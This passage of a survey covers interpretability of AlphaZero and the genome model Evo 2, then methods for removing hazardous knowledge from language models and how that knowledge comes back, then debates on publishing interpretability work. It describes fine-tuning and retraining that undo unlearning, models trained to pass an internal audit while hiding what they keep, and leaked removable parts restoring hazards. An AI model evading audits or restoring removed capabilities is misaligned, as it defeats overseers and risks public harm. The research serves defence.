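Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements probably involved things AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and was tested on the rest. It improved much more than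 it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from the activations for each collection of games. They then tried to rebuild each concept by combining k directions from one set or the other. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it with less error for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

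The novelty filter is a rough guide to what people know, because it measures what happens in games. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play, and AlphaZero's games may differ from human ones for reasons that have little to do with insight.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

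| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

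The players called some of the ideas new and unnatural, and Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but the combination seemed new, as did the kind of position in which AlphaZero used it.

All four scores went up, but the samples are tiny. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 that looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An average of 0.85 across these 13 concepts is a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the eight must have gained at least 13 between them to offset the two losses. Results that uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error of about 0.3, the gain would still be clearly above zero, but the evidence for it would be much weaker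 than the published figure suggests.

A larger problem is that the cause of the gain is unclear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that studying any of AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Their experiment with AI pupils included a control group that studied random positions, but their experiment with grandmasters did not. The grandmasters needed one because they never saw a concept vector. They learned from worked examples, which a strong chess program can supply for any position, and the researchers used interpretability only to choose and group them. The study is good evidence that the best players in the world can learn from such examples, but much weaker evidence that reading the network's internals made the difference. Schut and colleagues claim only a proof of concept, and the study doesn't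 show that the players became stronger or remembered what they had learned.

Chess is also an unusually easy subject for microscope AI. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so researchers could both get the concepts from it and use it to check the answers. In biology, checking a new claim usually requires an experiment.

### Features inside a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, built by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, with Nvidia and several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, it was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 whole genomes and other genetic samples. Its weights, code and training data are public.

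Evo 2 is relevant to network design as well as to dangerous knowledge, because its architecture, StripedHyena 2, descends from Hyena, a gated convolution that grew out of small recall tests. StripedHyena 2 combines convolutions with attention layers. According to The Decoder, it helped increase the length of DNA that the model can process at once from 8,000 letters in Evo 1 to a million in Evo 2. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) also names the architecture as the likely reason that Evo 2 beat Evo 1 at a design task, but this is uncertain because Evo 2 also trained on 30 times as much data. Arc also reports that Breslow and colleagues found stronger in-context learning in Evo 2 than in Qwen3 language models of similar size, so in-context learning does not require human language or a pure transformer.

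The interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Evo 2's 26th layer to see what the model had learned. Some of the resulting features corresponded to things biologists would recognise. Arc's list includes features for the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps) and introns (the parts it cuts out), places where proteins that control genes attach to DNA, and elements of a protein's structure.

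Goodfire and Arc validated many of the features by comparing them on a large scale with established biological concepts. Suppose biologists have labelled 160 exon boundaries in a genome, and a feature is active at 100 places, 80 of which are labelled boundaries. The feature is then right 80% of the time and finds half of the boundaries. A match like this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it shows that the model has learned real structure from raw sequence.

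But the 20 unlabelled places could be errors or boundaries that biologists have missed, and we can't tell which by comparing them with existing labels. The method validates a feature to the extent that the feature matches what people already know, so it can't confirm a discovery by itself. It also doesn't show whether Evo 2 uses the feature.

Goodfire has also built small classifiers on Evo 2's activations to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. It uses interpretability tools to explain each prediction in terms of the biological features that the variant disrupts. These explanations could help researchers decide what to examine next. Like probes, the classifiers still learn from known cases.

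### The viruses left out of Evo 2

For safety, Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. The developers kept phages, which infect only bacteria. Some language model developers also filter their training data for safety.

The exclusion worked as intended in the released model. Arc Institute found that Evo 2 is worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. When testers tried to get around the safeguard, the model's output for the proteins of disease-causing viruses was "effectively random". Interpretability tools are unlikely to recover detailed knowledge that a model never acquired, so leaving out data protects against these tools as well as against ordinary use.

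These results come from the model's own developers and apply to the model as they released it. They don't show how well the limit holds if someone changes the model, which anyone can do because the weights are public. Arc says future versions will need further safety work as they become more capable.

### Confirmed results and where they came from

Experiments have confirmed several of Evo 2's outputs, but none of the main results came from reading the model's internals. After further training on phage genomes, Evo 2 designed complete phages, and 16 of 285 worked in the laboratory. These were the Evo project's first AI-designed organisms to pass an experimental test, and they depended on the extra training and the model's ordinary ability to generate DNA.

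In another project, Arc used separate predictive models to guide Evo 2 as it designed stretches of DNA with a chosen pattern of open and closed regions, which affects how easily a cell can read them. Some of the patterns spelled "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code. Measurements of the finished DNA matched the predictions closely, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Making regions more open in one type of human cell than in another was harder, and only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

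Other findings came from the model's scores alone, without anyone looking inside it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it could sort genetic variants in farm animals, and it scored 0.921 on the same scale. When they compared only variants of the same type, the score fell to 0.844, so part of the first result came from recognising types of variant. Zhu and colleagues found that Evo 2's scores for variants in one region of the human genome reflect how much each variant may contribute to the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

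The case for microscope AI would be stronger if researchers found an unknown pattern inside a model and then confirmed it by experiment. Goodfire found features inside a model, but they matched known biology. The phages were new, but researchers produced them by running a model rather than by studying its internals. Cooper and colleagues came closer in 2022, when they analysed an image classifier and identified previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict which proteins immune cells make, though they did not establish the cause.

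*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a mixed record since then. Sparse autoencoders applied to protein models have recovered binding sites and structural motifs, which biologists already knew about. None of the interpretability cases the paper discusses led to a new biological mechanism that an experiment confirmed, and in some, the models predicted well without having learned the mechanism at all.

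Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells, and researchers hoped that the models' internals would reveal which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, catalogued more than 107,000 features in two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched entries in biological databases. But a control experiment with data from several tissues found knowledge of gene regulation for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down.

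A second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), tested the connections between features. Kendiukhov disabled features one at a time, recorded what changed further along the network, and compared the results with experiments that had reduced the activity of particular genes. The model's internal connections predicted the direction of the effect correctly 56.4% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The interventions revealed how the models compute, but the models had mostly learned which genes tend to be active together, and two genes can rise and fall together because a third controls both.

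Physics is an even clearer case because the right answer is known. Posner and colleagues describe how Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the paths accurately, but probing showed that they had not learned Newton's laws. A researcher who extracted the models' rule and took it for a law of nature would have been wrong, even if the rule described the models accurately.

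Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that it can't extract an explanation the model didn't learn in training. The distinction matters less for AlphaZero, because a concept that helps it win is useful to a chess player even if it describes nothing deeper. It matters a great deal for a scientific model, or for someone seeking hazardous knowledge, because a rule that worked on the training data may fail when someone acts on it. Posner and colleagues propose building models around reusable mechanisms from the start, so that what they learn is easier to understand. If that worked, the same architecture would make discoveries easier to extract, including any that its developers didn't want found.

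## Removing hazardous knowledge, and designing networks so that it can be removed

To guard against extraction, developers can try to leave no hazardous knowledge in the model. They can train the knowledge out of a finished model, keep it out of the training data, or design the network so that the knowledge is concentrated in a part they can remove. Each approach can make a model fail questions it would otherwise answer, which may be enough if outsiders can only send it prompts. It is much harder to stop someone with white-box access, who can read the model's activations and retrain its weights.

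### The standard test

Most of this research measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 questions written by specialists. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%.

Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would spread those facts, so the public questions cover knowledge that leads up to them, is closely related to them or is one component of them. Experts removed any questions they judged sensitive. Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and tested two models on them. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for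 the sensitive ones.

A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. Test-taking tricks can also inflate scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Companies still use WMDP, but not by itself. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon gave its model 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, and also studied how much the model helps people.

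### Training knowledge out of a finished model

Li, Pan and colleagues released an unlearning method with the test, and a variant of it called RMU has become the usual point of comparison. RMU trains a finished model on hazardous text and ordinary text together. If h stands for the activations at one layer, h₀ for the original model's activations and r for a fixed random vector, training reduces

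loss = ‖h(hazardous) − r‖² + α ‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

The first term scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text. The second, weighted by α, preserves the model's processing of other text.

The original method lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, an open chat model, from 76.3% to 30.9%, while its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the removal was imprecise. In a smaller model, the method also sharply reduced knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, most of which is harmless.

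Early checks suggested that the hazardous knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that quickly succeeded against the original model failed after unlearning, though Li, Pan and colleagues tried it on just two questions.

### Measuring how much comes back

A low score after unlearning has two possible explanations: the model has lost the knowledge, or it has only become harder to reach. To tell them apart, an auditor tries to recover the knowledge and calculates

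recovered fraction = (score after recovery − score after unlearning) / (score before unlearning − score after unlearning)

Suppose a model scores 60% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 55% after the recovery attempt. Unlearning removed 30 points and the auditor recovered 25 of them, so the recovered fraction is 25/30, or 83%.

Some published figures use a different formula. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) divides the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original stays at 60% in the example, this ratio is 55/60, or 92%. On a four-choice test, a model that has lost everything would still have a ratio of 25/60, or 42%, from guessing. The ratio is therefore higher than the recovered fraction unless recovery is complete, so the two aren't directly comparable.

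Attempts to recover removed knowledge have also given quite different results depending on the method. An auditor can read the model's activations without changing its weights, or retrain the model and see what it answers.

### Recovery by reading internals

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested unlearning on harmless material, including profiles of made-up authors, news articles and text about Harry Potter. They trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a passage belonged to the material the model was meant to forget. The probes could still do this after every major unlearning method tested.

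They then divided the information in the original model into the part that unlearning had removed and the part that the original and unlearned models shared. For example, if the original's activations hold 0.8 bits about whether a passage belongs to the forgotten material, and the two models share 0.6 of those bits, unlearning has removed 0.2. Models that shared more with their originals were also more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct forgotten text. But the probe only classifies whether each passage belongs to the forgotten material. A model's activations might indicate that a passage about a made-up author does, even if the model doesn't contain the author's birthplace, so this result is far from showing that a fact can be recovered.

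Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for something more specific. They examined 398 public models that had gone through one of eight unlearning methods, again with made-up authors as the material to forget. They asked questions that pointed to an author without giving the name, and kept the cases where the model didn't give the name either. A relative of the logit lens then showed how often the name was among the ten likeliest tokens at an intermediate layer. If A is that frequency, the score is

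residual access = (A of unlearned model − A of untaught model) / (A of original model − A of untaught model)

The untaught model is one that was never trained on the authors. A score of 0 means the unlearned model reveals no more than the untaught one, and a score of 1 means unlearning made no difference. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models revealed more than the untaught model. Medians for individual methods ranged from 0 to 1, so good unlearning does seem possible on this measure.

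The score also helped predict the effects of retraining. Models with more residual access regained the forgotten answers in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70). The score correlated more weakly with how many answers came back (0.35), and it barely predicted which facts would return.

Song and colleagues trained models to pass such an audit. Residual access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the remaining knowledge harder for the audit to detect. An audit that reads a model's internals is therefore most trustworthy when nobody has trained the model to pass it.

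### Recovery by retraining

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning truly removes that fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, than if the right answer had been 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between U(θ) and Y must be zero:

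I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate how much of the removed information a large model still holds after unlearning, so researchers estimated it by retraining unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts and testing them on others. The year of one event gives no clue to the year of an unrelated one, so a model that answers correctly after retraining on other years must still have held the information.

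Most of the knowledge was still there after unlearning. In Llama 3 8B, the ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method that left the model's other knowledge nearly intact. This held for the dates of historical events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Unlearning looked more durable when the model had learned the facts in a short extra round of training instead of in pretraining. Models can only learn about made-up authors in such a round, so tests on these authors may make unlearning look better than it is.

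Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance on WMDP. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, observed the same in Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. RMU had lowered its biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, and ordinary instruction fine-tuning that excluded life-science material raised it to 78.3%, recovering 87% of the loss. A company that adapts an open model to its own business could undo the unlearning by accident.

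Retraining thus recovers much more from models unlearned with RMU than the probes of Li, Pan and colleagues did, so read-out tools would add little for someone who has the weights. They are more useful to auditors, because using them takes less compute than retraining and gives a rough warning of what retraining would recover.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with some viruses, avoids the problem of knowledge that stays hidden in a network after attempts to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two suspect terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a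 classifier to check flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

On a harder form of the WMDP biology test, which doesn't show the model the answer options together, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text of the kind the filter had removed, while defences added after training withstood less than a tenth as much further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

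O'Brien and colleagues found that one white-box attack, which altered the filtered models' activations directly, worked better than expected. It raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the harder form of the test. They suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than uncovering knowledge, which would fit the weakness of the multiple-choice format.

The clearest limit of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts, because filtering had left their ability to read and reason intact. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and information in the prompt. The team points out that anyone who can supply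 the missing documents could also read them without the model. The model's help would matter more if the documents were hard to understand or the task required combining many of them.

It is unclear how well the result applies to much larger models. O'Brien's team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology questions, so there was less knowledge to suppress than in a leading model. Models can sometimes infer facts that no single document in their training data states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

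According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, most leading developers already do some basic data filtering. Outsiders can rarely judge how well it works, since developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed.

### The trouble with labels

Filtering works well only if documents are labelled accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a collection with 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would catch 980, miss 20 and throw out about 1,250 harmless ones.

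Rathi and Radford discard less useful text by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, since an otherwise harmless article may contain one hazardous passage. According to the summary of their results in *DETER* (2026), this preserves more useful knowledge for the same amount of suppression, works better in larger models and tolerates some wrong labels if pretraining is long enough. However, the model still learns from any hazardous documents that the filter misses.

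Another approach is to let the model learn the material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. A lookup memory already comes close to this for rare facts, as researchers found when they zeroed the tables in DeepSeek's model. But nobody designed that memory to separate hazardous facts from harmless ones.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking to make such a separation during pretraining. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for hazardous knowledge. In their larger experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, one of which is left unlabelled and includes any text the developer is unsure about.

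| Training text | While the model processes it | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | The whole network is active | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled harmless | The reserved part is switched off | Only the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | Everything |

Networks learn from gradients, which show how much to change each weight, and in which direction, to reduce the error. Suppose the gradients for one hazardous sentence would change an ordinary weight by 0.3 and a reserved weight by 0.2. The method sets the first change to zero and applies only the second. Harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which removes whatever the model had stored only there.

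This method differs most from filtering in how it handles hazardous documents that the labels missed. Although these documents can update any weight, what the network learns from them mostly goes into the reserved part. Once that part has begun to specialise in hazardous text, it does much of the processing whenever such text appears, so it also receives most of the corrections. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients, finding that unlabelled hazardous examples produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others. In effect, the labelled examples create an inductive bias that determines where the network stores hazardous knowledge from unlabelled text.

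They measured how much knowledge escapes removal by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, went unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage, which here is 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. With filtering, a model learns from every token that the filter misses, so leakage is 100% by definition.

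Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5 and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. That trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes, all tiny by current standards. Spanish is also much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov's team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. For any given level of general knowledge, the method removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

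They then measured how much retraining on biology each model needed to match an ordinary one. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens, the two filtered models 85 and 92 million, and the one with selective gradient masking 92 million. So selective gradient masking resisted retraining about as well as filtering out the articles. Shilov and colleagues could only measure how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer WMDP questions. They also expect selective gradient masking to share filtering's weakness to information in the prompt.

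### Separate modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They add a small feed-forward module to each layer for every restricted subject, so that the layer computes

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if a user may access knowledge of the subject and 0 if not. In one experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. This way, one training run could replace five runs on differently filtered data.

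In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave nearly the same result as filtering. Larger models lost more of their knowledge of the restricted subject, while their other knowledge held up. This is better evidence about scale than the leakage results, though it measures something different. The retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues warn that someone with much more data or computation should expect to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

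### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Both of these designs require pretraining from scratch. REX, a method Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, works on existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a component called the router chooses the experts for each token, so a developer can add or remove experts without rebuilding the rest.

REX first finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. If the router picks one expert for 30% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones, the difference is 25 points. An expert picked for 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general ones has a difference of only 2 points, even though it processes more of the hazardous text than the first. REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies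 and general text updates only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, the developer removes the copies.

This doesn't remove enough, because some of the knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts of the network that REX never retrains, such as attention. Jin's team therefore follows the cut with a light round of RMU. The table shows Qwen3.5's biology scores on WMDP.

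| Version of the model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 |
| New experts cut out, no cleanup | 62.9 |
| Cleanup only, nothing moved or cut out | 41.6 |
| New experts cut out, then cleanup | 32.4 |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8 |
| Cut out and cleaned, then fine-tuned | 63.0 |
| Cleaned, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then cut out | 42.8 |

The cut alone lowered the score by 20 points, and the cleanup lowered it by another 30. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. The choice of experts mattered. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3%, while removing the same number of original experts at random left it almost unchanged at 78.9%.

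The 63.0% in the second-to-last row is a better guide to what happens when someone downloads the public model and fine-tunes it, because that model doesn't include the new experts. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% in the last row, which applies when a developer fine-tunes the complete model and removes the experts just before release. The experts absorb much of the returning knowledge during fine-tuning, so removing them removes that knowledge too. RMU reached 78.3% after the same fine-tuning. The recovered fraction is 60% for the downloader and 20% for the developer, compared with 87% for RMU.

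The 63.0% is also nearly the same as the score before the cleanup. Intern-S2 likewise scored 64.3% before the cleanup and 64.6% after cleanup and fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning and left only the effect of the cut, as we would expect from the earlier audits. But Google's Gemma 4 scored 70.2% before the cleanup and only 55.7% after fine-tuning. In all three models, cybersecurity knowledge returned less than biology knowledge. Since this fine-tuning avoided the life sciences, deliberate retraining on hazardous text would probably recover more.

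Against a white-box attacker, REX improves on unlearning but is not yet a substitute for filtering. However, a developer can apply REX without repeating a pretraining run, which filtering would require.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue against removal altogether, on the grounds that a model can refuse hazardous questions precisely only if it has the knowledge needed to answer them. Their method, Token Inoculation, published in July 2026, continues a model's training on text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. The model learns to give hazardous answers when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The provider never uses the marker when serving the public.

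In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the biology score on WMDP fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. This is below chance because the model refused most of the questions. Its average on MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model that had learned to refuse without also learning the hazardous answers scored 1.9% on WMDP, but its MMLU average dropped to 47.9%. This model also refused 97 of 166 questions on ordinary virology, while the model with the marker refused 33.

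Lee and colleagues also found that an unlearned model's wrong answers can still be informative, a weakness that multiple-choice tests can't detect. When models had to write out their answers, the one unlearned with RMU was usually wrong, but 13.8% of its answers contained details that at least one of three AI judges considered usable. With the marker, the figure was 6.9%.

This approach does not protect against someone who has the weights, a case Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude. The knowledge remains in the model, and the protection depends on the provider controlling the model. A user gains nothing by typing the marker into a prompt, but the provider has no control over someone running a private copy. The approach therefore suits closed models, for which precise refusals may be worth more than removal. Lee and colleagues say an open release would need a further defence that acts on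 the weights.

### What a removable part gives away

Designs with removable parts also keep the hazardous knowledge intact in the removed part, unless the developer destroys that part. Shilov, Roland and Jin all present this as a benefit, because a company could give the full model to trusted virologists or security researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, it regained nearly all of its biology score.

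The same result suggests that if the removed experts leaked, anyone with the public model might be able to restore most of the hazardous knowledge at once, without retraining or skill in interpretability. This is an inference, since Jin's team put the experts back as a developer would and did not study a leak. The stolen file could be small, because the new experts in Qwen3.5 are 8 of 264 in each layer, or about 3%. An ordinary unlearned model has no missing piece to steal, although retraining can bring back much of the removed knowledge.

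Separating hazardous knowledge may also help an attacker find it. In an ordinary network, hazardous and harmless knowledge share the same weights, so someone who wanted to study the hazardous part would first have to locate it. In a full model built for removal, the developer has already isolated that part. Read-out tools might work better on it, but this too is an inference, and the advantage is probably modest because someone who has the full model can simply run it.

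How much these risks matter depends on whether the developer keeps a copy of the reserved part. If the developer deletes every copy, nothing is left to leak, and small models trained with selective gradient masking then resist retraining about as well as filtered ones. But the developer can then no longer give trusted users a version with the hazardous knowledge, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to prefer a removable part to a filter. A developer who wants both versions has to guard the removed part as carefully as the weights of an unrestricted model.

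## Arguments over publishing interpretability research and tools

Interpretability researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether to publish everything they find. Some worry that their results will help other people build more powerful models sooner, and others that their tools will help someone misuse an existing model. A developer can restrict access to a model's weights, but researchers can't take back an idea after publishing it.

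### Whether safety would benefit first

According to the 2019 account of Chris Olah's views that described microscope AI, interpretability could also change how people design networks. Engineers would understand why a model works, how to improve it and where it might fail, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has never seen a builder analyse a bridge's structure may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

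One objection to using interpretability to design better networks is that it also speeds up capabilities. Hubinger replies, in effect, that it would do so only if it substantially changed how people build models. In that case, machine learning would become a field in which people understand what they make, which he thinks would be worth some acceleration.

Olah added that trial and error and automated architecture search were "formidable competitors" to design from principles. His team had found that the neurons detecting three-dimensional curvature in the image classifier InceptionV1 all form in one place, which suggested adding neurons there. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and built a much better model. Olah therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits well before it sped up capabilities, and said he would be more cautious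 if it were already speeding them up.

Later work supports Olah's view that the competition is strong. Allen-Zhu found Canon layers by experiment, and the Qwen team found its attention gate by comparing variants. It is less clear whether safety or design would benefit first. H3, whose designers drew on research into induction heads, appeared in 2022. Anthropic reports that it used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release in 2026. Other tools may have helped safety earlier, and H3 owed only part of its design to interpretability, but interpretability clearly began to influence design before auditing was reliable.

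The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that people will understand current models but not the better model that follows. Theorists might explain how current models work, and experimenters might use the explanations to narrow their search and find the better model by trial and error. Something like this happened when the Qwen team analyzed outliers before introducing its gated residual, which the team kept because it performed well.

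Some people would separate research on what a particular trained model has learned, which mostly helps safety, from research on why an architecture works, which mostly helps capabilities. But Olah expected findings about trained models to lead to findings about architectures. An ordinary experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of feedback, because the error either falls or doesn't, while understanding the resulting model could give far more. Work on gather-and-aggregate heads supports Olah's expectation. Bick and colleagues found these heads inside trained models, and researchers later used them in a method for choosing which attention heads to keep in a hybrid model.

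Olah had also interviewed machine learning researchers about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all said they wanted it to show them how to improve their models. If so, the field would probably attract the most effort just as it began to help advance capabilities.

### The argument for closing successful research

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* in 2023. His argument runs as follows:

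1. Interpretability is among the best research for making a good outcome from AI more likely.
2. If it succeeds well enough to matter strategically, it will produce serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe.
3. Sharing those improvements publicly would shorten the time available for safety work, probably without improving the overall odds.
4. Researchers should therefore begin working in private before they reach that point.

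In 2023, Soares guessed that interpretability research was not yet near insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth, so he did not ask researchers to stop publishing. He would welcome a network across organisations whose members shared results freely with each other and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it was much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than to keep interpretability research private.

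The evidence on architectures cannot show whether dangerous improvements would come before safety. Interpretability has contributed to a few useful components so far, and Orgad and colleagues still attribute most architectural progress to trial and error. Someone who agrees with Soares can reply that weak tools do little for either safety or capabilities, so we should expect a harmless record until the tools improve.

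One comment on Soares's post gives a reason the record might change. As models become more expensive, so does tinkering with them, and developers may look to interpretability for ideas instead. The amount of computing Allen-Zhu's large comparison required makes this plausible. Automated search on small models would reduce the pressure to turn to interpretability, provided tests on small models continue to predict results on large ones.

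Another commenter on the post objects that Soares treats interpretability as a source of insights, when much of the work consists of building tools, which improve because many people use them, complain about them and make small repairs. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner over five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Bazzani and Mossing's work on verbalisers supports the point about repairs. They found that further training made some descriptions less informative, and they developed a way to make claims more accurate. A closed network of researchers might have found the same problem, but fewer people would have been looking for it.

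### Deciding case by case

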